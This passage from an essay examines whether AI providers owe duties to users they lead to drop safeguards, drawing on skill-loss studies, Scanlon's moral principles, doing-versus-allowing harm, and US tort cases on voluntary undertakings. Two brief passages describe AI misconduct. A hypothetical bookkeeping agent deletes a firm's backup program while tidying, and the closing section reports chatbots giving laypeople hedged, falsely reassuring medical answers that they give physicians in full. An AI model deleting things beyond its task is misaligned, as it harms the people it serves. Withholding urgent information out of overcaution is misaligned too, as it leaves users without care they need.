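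The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. From recordings of the sessions, Shen and Tamkin found that the typical developer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. Four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, close to the average for the group without AI. These subgroups are tiny, and participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

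Some participants in the AI group did sense what they had missed, and reported feeling "lazy" or still having gaps in their understanding. But they had just taken a difficult quiz, which may have made those gaps apparent, and few jobs include such a quiz.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and its paid volunteers had no need to use Trio again. It used GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Programmers now hand whole tasks to agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they leave people with less to do, but their experiment did not test this.

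AI can also help people build skills when they do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, which is a large effect. In an older experiment with 274 people, reported in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced gains of 17 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for people who got no help. A provider whose product leaves learners without a skill therefore cannot easily argue that using AI made this unavoidable.

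### Calculators and maps

People have lost skills to machines before without much regret. Few adults can extract a square root by hand, and nobody thinks calculator makers owe them anything for it. If people lose other skills to AI, perhaps that is no great loss either.

This objection is right about many skills, but not about those that still work as safeguards. A skill is still a safeguard if it would catch or limit a harm when the system fails, and nothing else would do so just as well. Long division no longer qualifies, because calculators almost never miscalculate and a broken one can be replaced. But people still mistype numbers, so estimation remains a safeguard. A shopkeeper with a rough idea of the total will notice a bill that is ten times too high.

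A skill that one person no longer needs may still be vital to another. Rinta-Kahila notes that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way. A city driver who loses it can follow road signs or borrow a passenger's phone, but a hiker in fog with a flat battery needs to know how to use a map and compass. Pilots must also rely on their own skills when an autopilot fails. Bastani and colleagues cite advice from the US Federal Aviation Administration that pilots should minimise their use of autopilot to stay in practice.

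In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Allan Tucker of Brunel University asked whether doctors' loss of skill in colonoscopy matters if the doctor and the AI together find more cancer. One reason it might, given by Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, is that a cyberattack could make the AI unavailable. Another is that the AI can only mark growths that the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer the camera into every fold of the bowel. If doctors become less thorough, patients may be worse off even when the AI is on.

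Programming involves both types of skill. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz because anyone can fix a syntax error with a web search or a query to an AI. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need in order to supervise a system that writes code for them. The largest loss was therefore in a skill that still works as a safeguard. That could change if a second AI system became better than any programmer at finding errors and did not tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

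Skills for checking AI systems can quickly become less useful. In 2023, GPT-4 got about half of school mathematics problems wrong, and students needed some algebra to notice the errors. Current models seldom get such problems wrong, so algebra has lost most of its value as a check on them.

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for keeping such skills. They argue that a child who has not mastered fractions cannot go on to algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions, and that the same holds for reading and critical reasoning. On this view, a skill that is useless as a safeguard can still be necessary for learning a skill that is a useful one. The argument is persuasive for children, although the experiments that prompted it tested adults. It is weaker for an adult who learned algebra long ago and has only become slow at fractions.

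## The moral case for a duty to people led to rely

Evidence that people stop checking and lose skills shows at most that a provider could have seen it coming. It takes a moral argument to show that the provider owes them anything. A simple version has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The provider led the user to drop a safeguard.
2. This exposed the user to a risk that the safeguard would have reduced.
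3. The provider could foresee this.
4. Anyone who foreseeably exposes another person to a risk in this way must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.
5. Therefore, the provider must take reasonable steps to prevent the user's loss.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first three are factual and have to be established case by case. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, which is a moral principle.

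### What a provider can dispute

A provider can deny premise 1 by showing that people no longer had the safeguard when they began using its product. Some of the Claude users who dismissed therapy may have given up on it years earlier, in which case Claude did not lead them to drop it.

A weaker defence is that a rival would have had the same effect. Suppose an AI tax assistant persuades a customer to let her accountant go, and a competitor's assistant would have done so a month later. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, discusses a case by Frances Howard-Snyder that counts against this defence. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died anyway, yet Sassan has plainly killed him, so people can be responsible for a harm that would have happened without them. The competitor may still affect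 how much worse off the customer is, depending on the baseline for the comparison.

Premise 2 is false if the safeguard was worthless. Developers who approve 97 percent of an agent's requests lose little protection when they let it act without approval. The premise also concerns only the risk that the safeguard would have reduced. A user may face more of that risk and still benefit overall, and whether that benefit cancels the duty is a separate question.

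Premise 3 requires knowledge of a pattern, not of individuals. A company need not know that a particular bookkeeper can no longer spot a wrong figure, so long as it should know that people in her position often lose that ability. Without a requirement like this, the duty would be unlimited, because almost everything people do has harmful effects that nobody could predict.

Premise 4 is too broad. A good, cheap restaurant may lead its regulars to forget how to cook, and its owner may notice. If the restaurant closes, the regulars will eat badly for a while, but few people would say that the owner owed them cooking lessons. Defending the premise requires a narrower principle that covers the tax assistant but not the restaurant.

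### Scanlon's principles

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed principles of this kind in his article "Promises and Practices" (1990) and in chapter 7 of his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He wanted to explain the duty to keep promises without appealing to a social custom of promising, so he began with what people owe each other when nobody has promised anything.

Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, mentions Scanlon's case of a spear and a boomerang. One person gets another to do something by letting them expect a favour in return, then does not do the favour. Scanlon thinks the first person has acted wrongly, even though the two have made no promise and share no custom of promising.

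His general theory is that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, he compares the burdens it would place on some people with the burdens others would bear without it. He argues that several principles about expectations pass this test.

The principle of due care applies while an expectation is forming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, people must take care not to lead others to form "reasonable but false expectations" about what they will do, when they have good reason to believe that the others would lose significantly by relying on those expectations. A related principle forbids deliberately manipulating someone into acting by raising an expectation one does not intend to fulfill.

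The principle of loss prevention applies when I have intentionally or negligently led you to expect that I will do something, and I have good reason to believe that you will suffer a significant loss if I don't. I must then take reasonable steps to prevent that loss.

Suppose the maker of the tax assistant tells customers that it will update the software for each year's tax rules. If the maker has made no arrangements to do so, it violates the principle of due care. If it has made careful arrangements but drops them two years later for lack of money, it took due care at the start, but the principle of loss prevention still applies because customers have since dismissed their accountants.

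Loss prevention is close to premise 4 but narrower. It applies only if the loss is significant and the person under the duty created the expectation intentionally or negligently. Loss prevention does not apply to the restaurant owner, because nothing the owner said or carelessly implied led anyone to expect that the restaurant would stay open for ever.

The principle needs some stretching to apply to AI, because Scanlon wrote about expectations of what a person will do. Some of users' expectations do concern the provider's conduct, for example that it will keep the service running or will not replace the model without telling them. But users also rely on beliefs about the system itself, such as how often it makes mistakes. The same reasoning seems to extend to those beliefs, because a person who plans around a false error rate can lose as much as one who plans around a false assurance, and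 usually only the provider can measure the rate.

### Performing, warning or compensating

Loss prevention does not require a particular method. The maker of the tax assistant could keep the rules up to date after all, tell customers in September that it will stop so that they have time to find an accountant, or pay the penalties that its outdated rules cause. According to Pomona College, Scanlon's principles for cases without a promise allow a person to warn or compensate the other person instead of doing what they expected.

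This freedom is reasonable because the duty protects people from loss. A customer who finds a new accountant in good time has little to complain about, and the company has a legitimate interest in being able to change its plans.

However, the company has less of this freedom with some safeguards. A warning helps only people who can still act on it. A customer can replace an accountant in a few weeks, but a bookkeeper who has lost a skill over ten years may need months of practice to recover it. Money can make up for a tax penalty, but it is poor compensation for a cancer that a doctor failed to notice. If the company can neither warn people in time nor compensate them adequately, the only reasonable option may be to keep the system running, at least until they have recovered some protection.

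A promise creates a stricter duty from the start. Scanlon's principle of fidelity applies if one person, A, intentionally leads another, B, to expect that A will do something, knows that B wants to be assured of this, and acts in order to give that assurance, and if both of them know all this. A must then do it unless B releases A or there is a special justification for not doing it. According to Scanlon, warning B early that A won't do it is not always enough, even if B has not yet made any decision that depends on the promise.

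He illustrates the difference with a man who has a guilty secret and asks someone who knows the embarrassing story to promise not to tell it. The man would have behaved no differently without the promise, so he loses nothing by relying on it, but telling the story would still wrong him. Without a promise, the principle of loss prevention would not cover him.

A company that promises to support a version of its software until 2030 must therefore do so unless its customers release it from the promise, but a company that has only led customers to rely on that support may stop sooner if it protects them from the consequences.

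It is also easy to avoid making a promise. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that speakers need only qualify what they say, for example by adding that they may change their minds. Scanlon thinks this burden is so small that nobody could reasonably reject the principle of fidelity because of it. Software companies often include such a qualification in their terms of service, but it does not change the expectations of a customer who saw the advertisement and never read the terms.

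### Two objections from the debate about promises

*Promises and Practices Revisited* (Kolodny and Wallace 2003) objects that Scanlon's explanation of promising is circular. Suppose I promise to mow your lawn. Under Scanlon's principle of fidelity, I have to mow it only if I have led you to expect that I will. But your reason for expecting it is that I have to. You need some other reason first, which Kolodny and Wallace find in the social practice of promising. People generally keep their promises, and those who benefit from that practice have a duty to uphold it. The practice gives you grounds to expect me to mow the lawn, and Scanlon's principle then explains why I wrong you in particular if I don't.

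Van Roojen defends Scanlon in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, pointing out that all the conditions for a promise can be met at the same moment, so the expectation doesn't have to exist earlier. He adds that the practice-based view has a similar problem, because it cannot easily explain why people kept promises before there was a practice to uphold.

The circularity objection does little to weaken a duty based on induced reliance, whether or not it succeeds against promises. A customer expects the tax assistant to catch her mistakes because it caught them last year, or because she saw an advertisement. Neither reason depends on her believing that the company has a duty to her, so basing the duty on her expectation is not circular.

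Stephen Smith's objection is harder to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that reliance can create an obligation only if the person was entitled to rely, and that the harm they suffer cannot give them that entitlement. Suppose I cancel my internet contract because my neighbour has left his wireless network open. When he sets a password, I may lose a day's work, but I had no right to expect the network to stay open, and my loss doesn't give me one.

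An invitation to rely on someone could entitle a person to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) attributes to Judith Jarvis Thomson the view that a promise is an invitation to rely, meaning to plan around what the other person will do. People can also invite reliance without making a promise. If my neighbour had told me to cancel my contract and use his network, he could hardly answer my complaint by saying that I had no right to rely on it. DoNotPay is in a similar position with customers who took its "robot lawyer" as a substitute for a human one.

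### Kant's walk

A story about Immanuel Kant is a good test of how much the invitation matters. According to The Conversation's *the ideas of Kant*, his neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. The story is partly a caricature because, as Freunde Kants' *Kant's Life* notes, he only became so regular in his later years.

Suppose one neighbour stops keeping her clock accurate and instead corrects it each afternoon when Kant passes. One day he stays at home to finish a chapter, and she misses her coach. The first three premises could all be true. His habit led her to neglect the clock, this made her more likely to be late, and he may well have known that his neighbours set their clocks by his walk. Yet it would be odd to say that he should have told them whenever he meant to stay in.

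Under Scanlon's method, this is because Kant could reasonably reject a principle as broad as premise 4. If he owed notice to everyone who happened to rely on his habits, he would have to find out who they were before changing his afternoon plans. The neighbour could protect herself by winding her clock and checking it against the church bells.

Now suppose he sells his neighbours a timekeeping subscription and tells them to get rid of their clocks. He chose to create their reliance and makes money from it, and he could have avoided the duty by saying nothing about their clocks. A neighbour without a clock also has more trouble protecting herself. If he then plans to go away for a week, he should at least tell his subscribers.

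In the original case, Kant walked for his own reasons, whereas AI companies usually sell their systems for people to rely on. Still, inviting people to use a product is not the same as inviting them to give up the alternatives. A clockmaker who sells someone a clock invites her to tell the time by it, but doesn't suggest that she throw the old one away. Similarly, a company that sells an AI scheduling assistant invites a business to rely on it for appointments, but the business may decide for itself to stop keeping a paper diary. DoNotPay went much further because it told its customers they could do without lawyers.

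The hardest case for this distinction is a company that never suggested dropping a safeguard but can see in its usage data that people are doing so. It is like Kant overhearing his neighbour offer her only clock for sale. Most people would say he should warn her because it would be easy, but he would show the same ordinary decency to anyone he could easily help, and it would not oblige him to keep walking on time for her sake.

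The company's position changes if its own design causes the behaviour. Suppose the maker of a medical chatbot finds that users have stopped reading the leaflets in their medicine boxes, and that far fewer stop when the chatbot sounds less certain. If the company keeps the confident tone because users prefer it, it is at least negligent about what they come to expect. Loss prevention covers negligence as well as intention. A company that foresees a loss can therefore have a duty to users it never explicitly invited to rely on it, provided that it helped to cause the loss by a choice it could have changed without undue burden.

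Premise 4 is easier to defend if it is narrowed accordingly to say that anyone who invites or negligently encourages another person to do without a safeguard must take reasonable steps to prevent the significant loss that foreseeably results. "Led" in premise 1 must then have the same narrower meaning, so a product that merely works well does not count as leading people to do without a safeguard.

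### Removing a barrier to harm

Scanlon's principles depend on expectations, but some people lose a safeguard without forming any. A bookkeeper's skill can fade without her thinking about what the maker of her software will do. The ethics of barriers offers a different approach. A safeguard is a barrier between a person and a harm, and it may matter who removed it.

Many philosophers believe that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In Woollard's example, a rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. She may drive on, although he will die, because the other two would die if she stopped. But if the boulder were blocking her road, it would be wrong for her to push it onto him to get through. If removing a safeguard is a way of doing harm, a provider that removes one needs a much stronger justification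 than a provider that merely fails to help.

Removing a barrier is hard to classify because the person who removes it acts, but something else does the damage. McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) is the best-known attempt to classify such cases. In one of his examples, a person leaps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has just set up. McMahan thinks that if the person's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills them, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two people jumping from another building, he only lets the first person die.

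For McMahan, removing a barrier counts as merely allowing harm only under two conditions. The person who removes the barrier must also have provided it, and the barrier must either need something more from that person or not yet have started to work. The firefighter meets both conditions, since the net was his and nobody had landed in it, but the enemy fails the first because he did not provide the net.

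To rule out the enemy's worse motive as the explanation, Woollard imagines an ordinary citizen whose motive is the same in both cases. He needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from a nearby fire. Woollard thinks he may take back his own net, allowing the person who is falling to die, but may not take a net that belongs to that person, because he would then be doing harm.

Suppose a small firm has its own program that backs up its accounts every night. An AI bookkeeping agent deletes the program while tidying the firm's computer, and a month later the disk fails. The program belonged to the firm and worked without help from the agent's provider. On both McMahan's view and Woollard's, deleting it counts as doing harm, even though the disk would have failed anyway. It is less clear whether the provider or only its system did the deleting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's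 *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard has argued that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to designers of machines depends partly on norms that people have yet to establish.

Now suppose the nightly backup was a feature of the provider's online service, and the provider discontinues it. The provider supplied this barrier and had to keep paying for servers to maintain it. By McMahan's conditions, the provider merely allows the loss. If it had instead given the firm a program that ran on the firm's computer without further effort from the provider, disabling that program remotely would count as doing harm. So it can matter both who supplied the barrier and whether it worked by itself.

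### When the provider created the need

Most cases of induced reliance involve both kinds of barrier. The firm had its own backup program, the provider told the firm that the built-in feature made the program unnecessary, and the provider later withdrew the feature. If we consider only the last step, the provider has just withdrawn a protection it had supplied itself.

An example by Warren Quinn, which Woollard discusses, shows what this leaves out. A helpful man usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour freezes to death. He has allowed the death but not caused it. If he had earlier persuaded the neighbour to cancel an arrangement with a heating company by saying he would always come, he would have far more to answer for, even though he did the same thing on the last day.

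A condition in McMahan's 1993 article applies to this version of the story. As Persson and Savulescu quote it in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), a person who withdraws aid merely lets someone die if he "is not causally responsible" for the need for that aid. The provider that talked the firm out of its backup program shares responsibility for the firm's need, so it doesn't meet this condition. McMahan later came to regard the withdrawal itself in such cases as letting someone die. But he accepted that the withdrawal may turn the earlier act, such as infecting the person with a disease, into a killing.

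This resembles what philosophers call letting oneself do harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a woman has poisoned a teapot that someone else drinks from every afternoon, and she can still warn him. Jason Hanna argues that her duty to warn him is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue, so she should warn him even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning. But it is weaker than the duty not to do harm, because she may not run over an innocent person on the way to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea.

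A provider that talked users out of a safeguard and then learns that its system is failing has a similar reason to put those users ahead of people it has never affected. The comparison slightly overstates the case, since poisoning a teapot is wrong from the start, unlike recommending a good product. A provider that gave honest and careful advice should have a weaker duty than the poisoner but a stronger one than a bystander.

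### How much weight ownership can bear

Philosophers disagree about how to classify removing barriers to harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count all such removals as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless counts them as allowing it. Rickless thinks even a passer-by may move a net from under one person to save five. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removals in a category of their own. In their view, people must sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. Matthew Hanser and Timothy Hall also favour a third category, and think it matters who has a right to the barrier.

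Persson and Savulescu think this attention to ownership hides a mistake. McMahan treats a life-support machine as needing more from its provider whenever it uses the provider's resources, even if nobody has to do anything to keep it running. But saying that the resources belong to the provider already implies that the provider may decide what to do with them. Persson and Savulescu suspect that McMahan classifies these withdrawals as letting die because he thinks they are permissible. If so, the classification cannot explain why they are permissible.

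Their criticism is a serious problem for a company that defends withdrawing a check by saying that the check was its own. Users who gave up their own protection at the company's suggestion dispute that the company was free to withdraw the check at will, and the company's ownership of the servers does not settle that dispute.

Owning a safeguard also does less to justify withdrawing it when the reason is trivial. Woollard imagines a man who takes back his own net because he doesn't want the heat to damage its expensive frame. Many people would call this murder, though they would not say the same of someone who never offered a net. She explains this by separating the distinction between doing and allowing from the distinction between acting and not acting, and she holds that both matter morally. A company that switches off a safety check to save a small sum is open to the same criticism, even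 if it had no duty to provide the check in the first place.

The ethics of barriers applies less well when users give up the safeguard themselves. In the burning-building cases, nobody persuades the person on the roof to fold up their own net. A customer who dismisses her accountant after reading an advertisement has made a decision, and her part in the loss may reduce what the company owes her. A skill that fades through disuse clearly belongs to the person, but nobody takes it away on a particular day. In both cases, the argument has to rest mainly on the provider's invitation or negligence.

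### Vulnerability without an invitation

The political theorist Robert Goodin would drop the requirement of an invitation. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argues that all our special responsibilities, such as those of parents, doctors and people who make promises, arise because other people are particularly vulnerable to what we do. The more one person's choices can affect another's interests, the greater the responsibility to protect those interests, and how the vulnerability arose is secondary.

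Goodin's view covers people whom the narrower principle leaves out. A lonely man might turn to a chatbot for support after falling out with his family and end up talking to nobody but the chatbot, even though the company did not encourage the quarrel and its chatbot kept suggesting that he call his sister. If the company then closed the service overnight, he might be hurt as badly as someone it had urged to cut those ties. His view gives the company a reason to limit the harm, for example by warning the man in advance and helping him find other support.

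It also gives a sensible result for Kant's walk. The neighbour is only slightly vulnerable to Kant, since she can easily find out the time in other ways. Kant's responsibility is correspondingly slight, and he doesn't have to tell the town his plans.

Vulnerability alone doesn't settle who should pay. Suppose a firm has lost its backups, and two software companies could restore them equally easily. One had told the firm to delete them, and the other had never heard of the firm. If only vulnerability mattered, the firm would have the same claim on both companies. Most people would say the first company should pay, and premise 1 explains why.

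Basing the duty on vulnerability alone could also give companies a bad incentive. A provider that owed the most to people with nowhere else to turn might prefer to exclude them, which would leave the lonely man with neither a chatbot nor a sister to talk to. A duty based on inducement avoids this problem because a company can reduce what it owes by no longer encouraging people to give up their other protection.

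Goodin's account may still justify a modest duty to people who became dependent without encouragement, such as a duty to warn them before a service closes. It would be harder to justify making the provider run the service at a loss for them, or pay for support they had lost before they started using it.

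## The tort rule on help that is voluntarily begun

American courts have long held that someone who chooses to begin protecting another person, without being obliged to, can acquire a duty to do it carefully. The rule is for people who come to depend on such protection, which lawyers call an *undertaking*. The leading cases are about railways, lighthouses and school crossings. Whether they help the user of an AI system depends on why the injured people won.

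### A watchman, a lighthouse and a crossing guard

The Erie Railroad kept a watchman at a busy road crossing in Cleveland, although no law required one. One day, as a train approached, he stayed in or beside his shanty and gave no warning until it was too late. The train hit a truck and injured Stewart, a passenger in the truck. Stewart knew about the watchman and had taken his absence from the road to mean it was safe to cross.

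In *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Stewart's award. The majority accepted that the railroad had no duty to hire a watchman in the first place. But because Stewart was a traveller "educated into reliance" on the watchman, the railroad had to take reasonable care that this reliance did not become a trap. It could end the service only after taking reasonable care to warn people. The railroad never explained the watchman's failure, so the court thought a jury could only conclude that the railroad had been negligent.

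Judge Tuttle agreed with the result but not with the majority's emphasis on what Stewart knew. The majority thought that a traveller who had never heard of the watchman would probably have to show that the crossing was dangerous enough to need one. Tuttle replied that a railroad cannot tell which of the people approaching a crossing know its practices, so it has to expect that any of them might. Some may learn of the watchman only a moment before they cross. In his view, a traveller's knowledge could affect whether the traveller had been careless, but not what the railroad owed him.

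Suppose an app has warned its users about dangerous drug combinations for years, and a careless update stops the warnings. One user stopped reading the leaflets in her medicine boxes long ago. Another installed the app this morning and doesn't know that it gives warnings. A working alert would have protected both, but under the majority's reasoning only the first has a clear claim. Tuttle's view seems better suited to a company with millions of users, which knows that many rely on a feature but seldom knows which ones.

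In 1951 a tug ran aground on Chandeleur Island when the Coast Guard's light there was out. Seawater caused more than $62,000 of damage to the fertiliser on its barge. The claimants alleged that a petty officer had failed to inspect the light's outdoor wiring properly and that nobody had checked the light in the more than three weeks since. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard "need not undertake the lighthouse service", but that once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working, to notice if it went out, and then to repair it or warn people.

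Four of the nine justices dissented, but the dispute was mainly about a statute that allows people to sue the government. The court also ruled before any trial, so it assumed that the claimants' account was true.

The duty to notice a failure is the part of the rule most relevant to AI. A sailor who sees no light may conclude that there is no danger nearby, and a missing alert can cause the same error of omission. Whoever runs a warning system therefore has to check that it still works.

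The third case most closely resembles giving up a safeguard. In 1967 Darryle Davis, aged six, started school in Brooklyn. His mother walked with him for the first two weeks and each day saw a crossing guard at a busy junction on the way. She then took a job and, because of the guard, did not arrange for anyone else to accompany him. One morning in November the guard called in sick. Despite their own rules, the police did not send a replacement or tell the school principal. A taxi hit the boy on his way home, causing severe brain damage.

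In *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), a taxi had hit a boy at a school crossing where the city had failed to post its usual guard. The New York Court of Appeals upheld a verdict that made the city 75 percent responsible and the taxi's owner 25 percent. A city does not normally owe individuals a duty to provide police protection, but this service protected a limited group, children crossing at set places and times, and the boy's mother had relied on it. The court reasoned that the boy was in greater danger than if the city had never posted a guard, because his mother would have found him an escort if there had been no guard to rely on. It added that if the police had been short of staff, telling the school principal could have been enough to meet the city's duty.

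The city induced the mother to stop escorting her son only by providing a guard every day, and never suggested that she stop. The moral argument treated this kind of inducement as too weak to create a duty, so the restaurant owner whose regulars had forgotten how to cook had none. The owner has no duty under the law either, but that is because the legal duty is limited to services that protect people. A crossing guard provides such a service, and parents are supposed to depend on it. The restaurant owner has undertaken to feed the regulars but not to keep them safe.

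### The Restatement tests

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the common law in works called Restatements. These do not bind courts, but many courts adopt their wording. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011) quotes the two main sections on undertakings from the second Restatement, published in 1965. The modern versions are sections 42 and 43 of the third Restatement, published in 2012.

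| Section | Whom it protects | When the duty applies (any one condition is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 323 | The person receiving the service | Carelessness increased the risk of harm, or the person relied on the service |
| Second, 324A | A third person | Carelessness increased the risk, the helper took over a duty that the recipient owed the third person, or either of them relied on the service |
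| Third, 42 | The person receiving the service | Carelessness increased the risk beyond what it was without the service, or the recipient or someone else relied on careful performance |
| Third, 43 | A third person | As in section 42, or the helper took over a duty that the recipient owed the third person |

The rule applies whether or not the helper charges for the service. Under the second Restatement, the service must be one that the helper should recognise as "necessary" for someone's protection. Under the third, it is enough that the helper knows or should know that the service will reduce the risk of physical harm. The third Restatement's test is easier to prove against the maker of a health chatbot, because few people would call a health chatbot necessary.

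Section 42 of the third Restatement also clarifies that increased risk is measured against having no service, rather than against a careful service. Suppose the drug app catches 80 of every 100 dangerous combinations but would catch 95 if the company maintained it carefully. A user who would otherwise have checked nothing cannot show an increased risk, because she is still safer with the app than without it. A user who stopped asking her pharmacist can show an increased risk, because the pharmacist would have caught 90.

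She may also have a claim based on reliance. The mother in Florence could have used either ground, because she relied on the guard when she decided not to arrange an escort, and that decision put her son in more danger.

### Insurers' inspections

Insurers often inspect the businesses they cover. If an inspector misses a hazard that later injures a worker, the worker may sue the insurer as a third person who should have benefited from the inspection. The insurer's liability depends largely on whether the inspection *supplanted* (replaced) the employer's own precautions or only *supplemented* them.

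Christopher Murphy, who worked for a recreational vehicle dealership, died when his forklift tipped over while he was using an unapproved attachment to tow a camper. His widow sued Sentry, the dealership's general liability insurer, arguing that Sentry's inspector should have spotted the danger and warned the dealership. The inspection had taken place two years before the accident (Delaney, 2014, *Lacking on Linkage to Liability*). A jury found for the widow, but the trial judge set the verdict aside.

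In *Murphy v. Sentry Insurance* (2014), the Vermont Supreme Court agreed that the plaintiff had no claim on any of the three grounds. The inspector had not increased the risk, because failing to discover a danger does not make it worse. He also had not taken over the dealership's duty to keep its workers safe. He had walked around with one of the owners and noted several obvious hazards, but had not undertaken to examine the forklift or find every hazard. Finally, no reasonable employer could have taken such a visit as approval of the forklift attachment.

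The widow would have had a much stronger case if Sentry had offered to run the dealership's safety programme and the dealership had dismissed its own safety officer as a result. Sentry's inspections would then have replaced one of the dealership's own precautions.

The same distinction applies to a hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans. If two radiologists read every scan and the hospital adds the AI as a third reader, the AI supplements their work. If the developer sells the system as a replacement for the second radiologist and the hospital accepts, the system supplants a safeguard. A patient with a missed tumour could then argue that the developer took over part of the hospital's duty, and the developer's marketing would be good evidence of what it undertook.

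However, people can drop a safeguard without anyone deciding to. The Polish doctors whose detection rate fell after they began using AI were still supposed to examine the whole bowel themselves, so the AI was officially a supplement. If they had started to look less carefully, the AI was replacing some of their attention. A court that followed Murphy would probably ask whether the hospital could reasonably have treated the AI as a substitute, and a developer that told doctors to keep looking would have a good argument that it could not. The test therefore works better when a hospital dismisses a radiologist than when a radiologist gradually stops concentrating. Evidence that the developer knew about complacency might narrow this gap, because the developer would then find it harder to call such reliance unreasonable.

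### What the rule leaves out

A helper is responsible only for what it undertook to do. In *Bell v. Hutsell*, a couple told their teenage son that they would monitor his party and would not tolerate drinking there. According to the complaint, underage guests drank in front of them, and the couple did little more than ask some of them not to drive. Daniel Bell, who was 18, drove away and died when his car hit a tree.

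The Illinois Supreme Court dismissed his mother's claim. The couple had not confiscated any drinks or sent anyone home, so they had not really begun the protection they had talked about. They had mentioned it only to their son, and no guest had relied on it. The evening would have gone the same way if they had said nothing. The court thought liability would punish people for "thinking out loud" and discourage them from offering help.

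On this reasoning, if an AI company tells its staff it will watch for signs of suicidal thinking and then does not, it owes no duty under this rule to a user who never heard of the plan. It would be different if the company told parents it would alert them, and they stopped asking their daughter how she was. According to a comment in the second Restatement that the court discusses, a promise can sometimes create a duty even if the service never starts, provided someone relied on the promise and was harmed as a result.

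The Restatement sections also cover only physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property such as the fertiliser. This excludes much of the harm that results when people give up safeguards in office work. A customer who dismisses her accountant and then pays a tax penalty has lost only money, so she would need a claim in contract or under the separate rules on careless or dishonest statements. Losing a skill is not a physical harm either, although a tumour missed as a result is. The rule is therefore most useful in fields such as medicine and transport.

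Reliance can be difficult to prove, because the claimant has to show what she would have done without the service. Darryle's mother could point to the two weeks in which she had walked with him herself, but many AI users could not produce evidence that clear. A court would need to know whether they had lost other support before they began to rely on the system, and the research on Claude conversations could not establish this. Chat logs may include a remark such as "I won't bother the doctor, then", but most users who drop a safeguard never mention it.

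### False reassurance

One evening in March 2014, Michael O'Malley could not reach his wife Priscilla, who was staying at a hotel about an hour away. He told the desk clerk he was afraid she was hurt and could not get to the phone. The clerk sent a maintenance worker, who later said he opened the door, called out and saw nobody in the dark. The clerk told O'Malley that the worker had gone in and that Priscilla was not there. O'Malley was relieved at first and did not leave for the hotel until about four in the morning. He found her unconscious on the floor with a ruptured aneurysm, and she can no longer form new memories.

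The trial judge dismissed the claim against the worker's employer, a staffing agency, ruling that it owed the couple no duty. In *O'Malley v. Hospitality Staffing Solutions* (2018), the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The judges held that a jury should decide what the worker had undertaken to do, which might have included finding out why Priscilla was not answering, not merely looking through the door. They also thought her husband might have delayed because of what he was told. They compared the case to an earlier one in which two people in a broken-down car waited for an Automobile Club tow truck and made no other arrangements. The tow truck driver failed to find them, and a drunk driver hit the car and killed one of them.

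The claim against the hotel's operator went to trial, and the California Court of Appeal upheld an award of about $90 million in *O'Malley v. Diamond Resorts Mgmt* (2023). After the first decision, the Association of Southern California Defense Counsel had complained in its *O'Malley v. Hospitality Staffing Solutions, LLC Amicus Letter in Support of Review* that the decision greatly expanded the liability of anyone who agrees, out of courtesy, to check on someone.

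Courts have applied the same reasoning to medical tests. Advocate's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*, an article by a lawyer who represents claimants, describes a 1972 California case against the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. The company medically examined an applicant for a pilot's job and hired him. His blood test had shown an abnormality, but the company's clinic filed the result without any doctor reading it. Several months later he learned that he had bone marrow cancer. The company did not have to examine him for his own benefit, but once it chose to, it had to take care in doing so.

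None of these decisions involved AI. In *Defensive AI*, a draft article, Gringras argues that the rule should extend to chatbots that give partial medical reassurance. He describes a woman who asks a chatbot about persistent headaches, worsening peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. These are signs of a possible pituitary tumour, and she needs an urgent scan. The chatbot tells her that headaches are common, that screens cause eye strain, and that she might see her doctor if the symptoms continue. When a physician describes the same symptoms, it names the tumour and recommends the scan. Gringras reports that his own study of six leading models found similar differences between answers to laypeople and to physicians, which he attributes to safety training.

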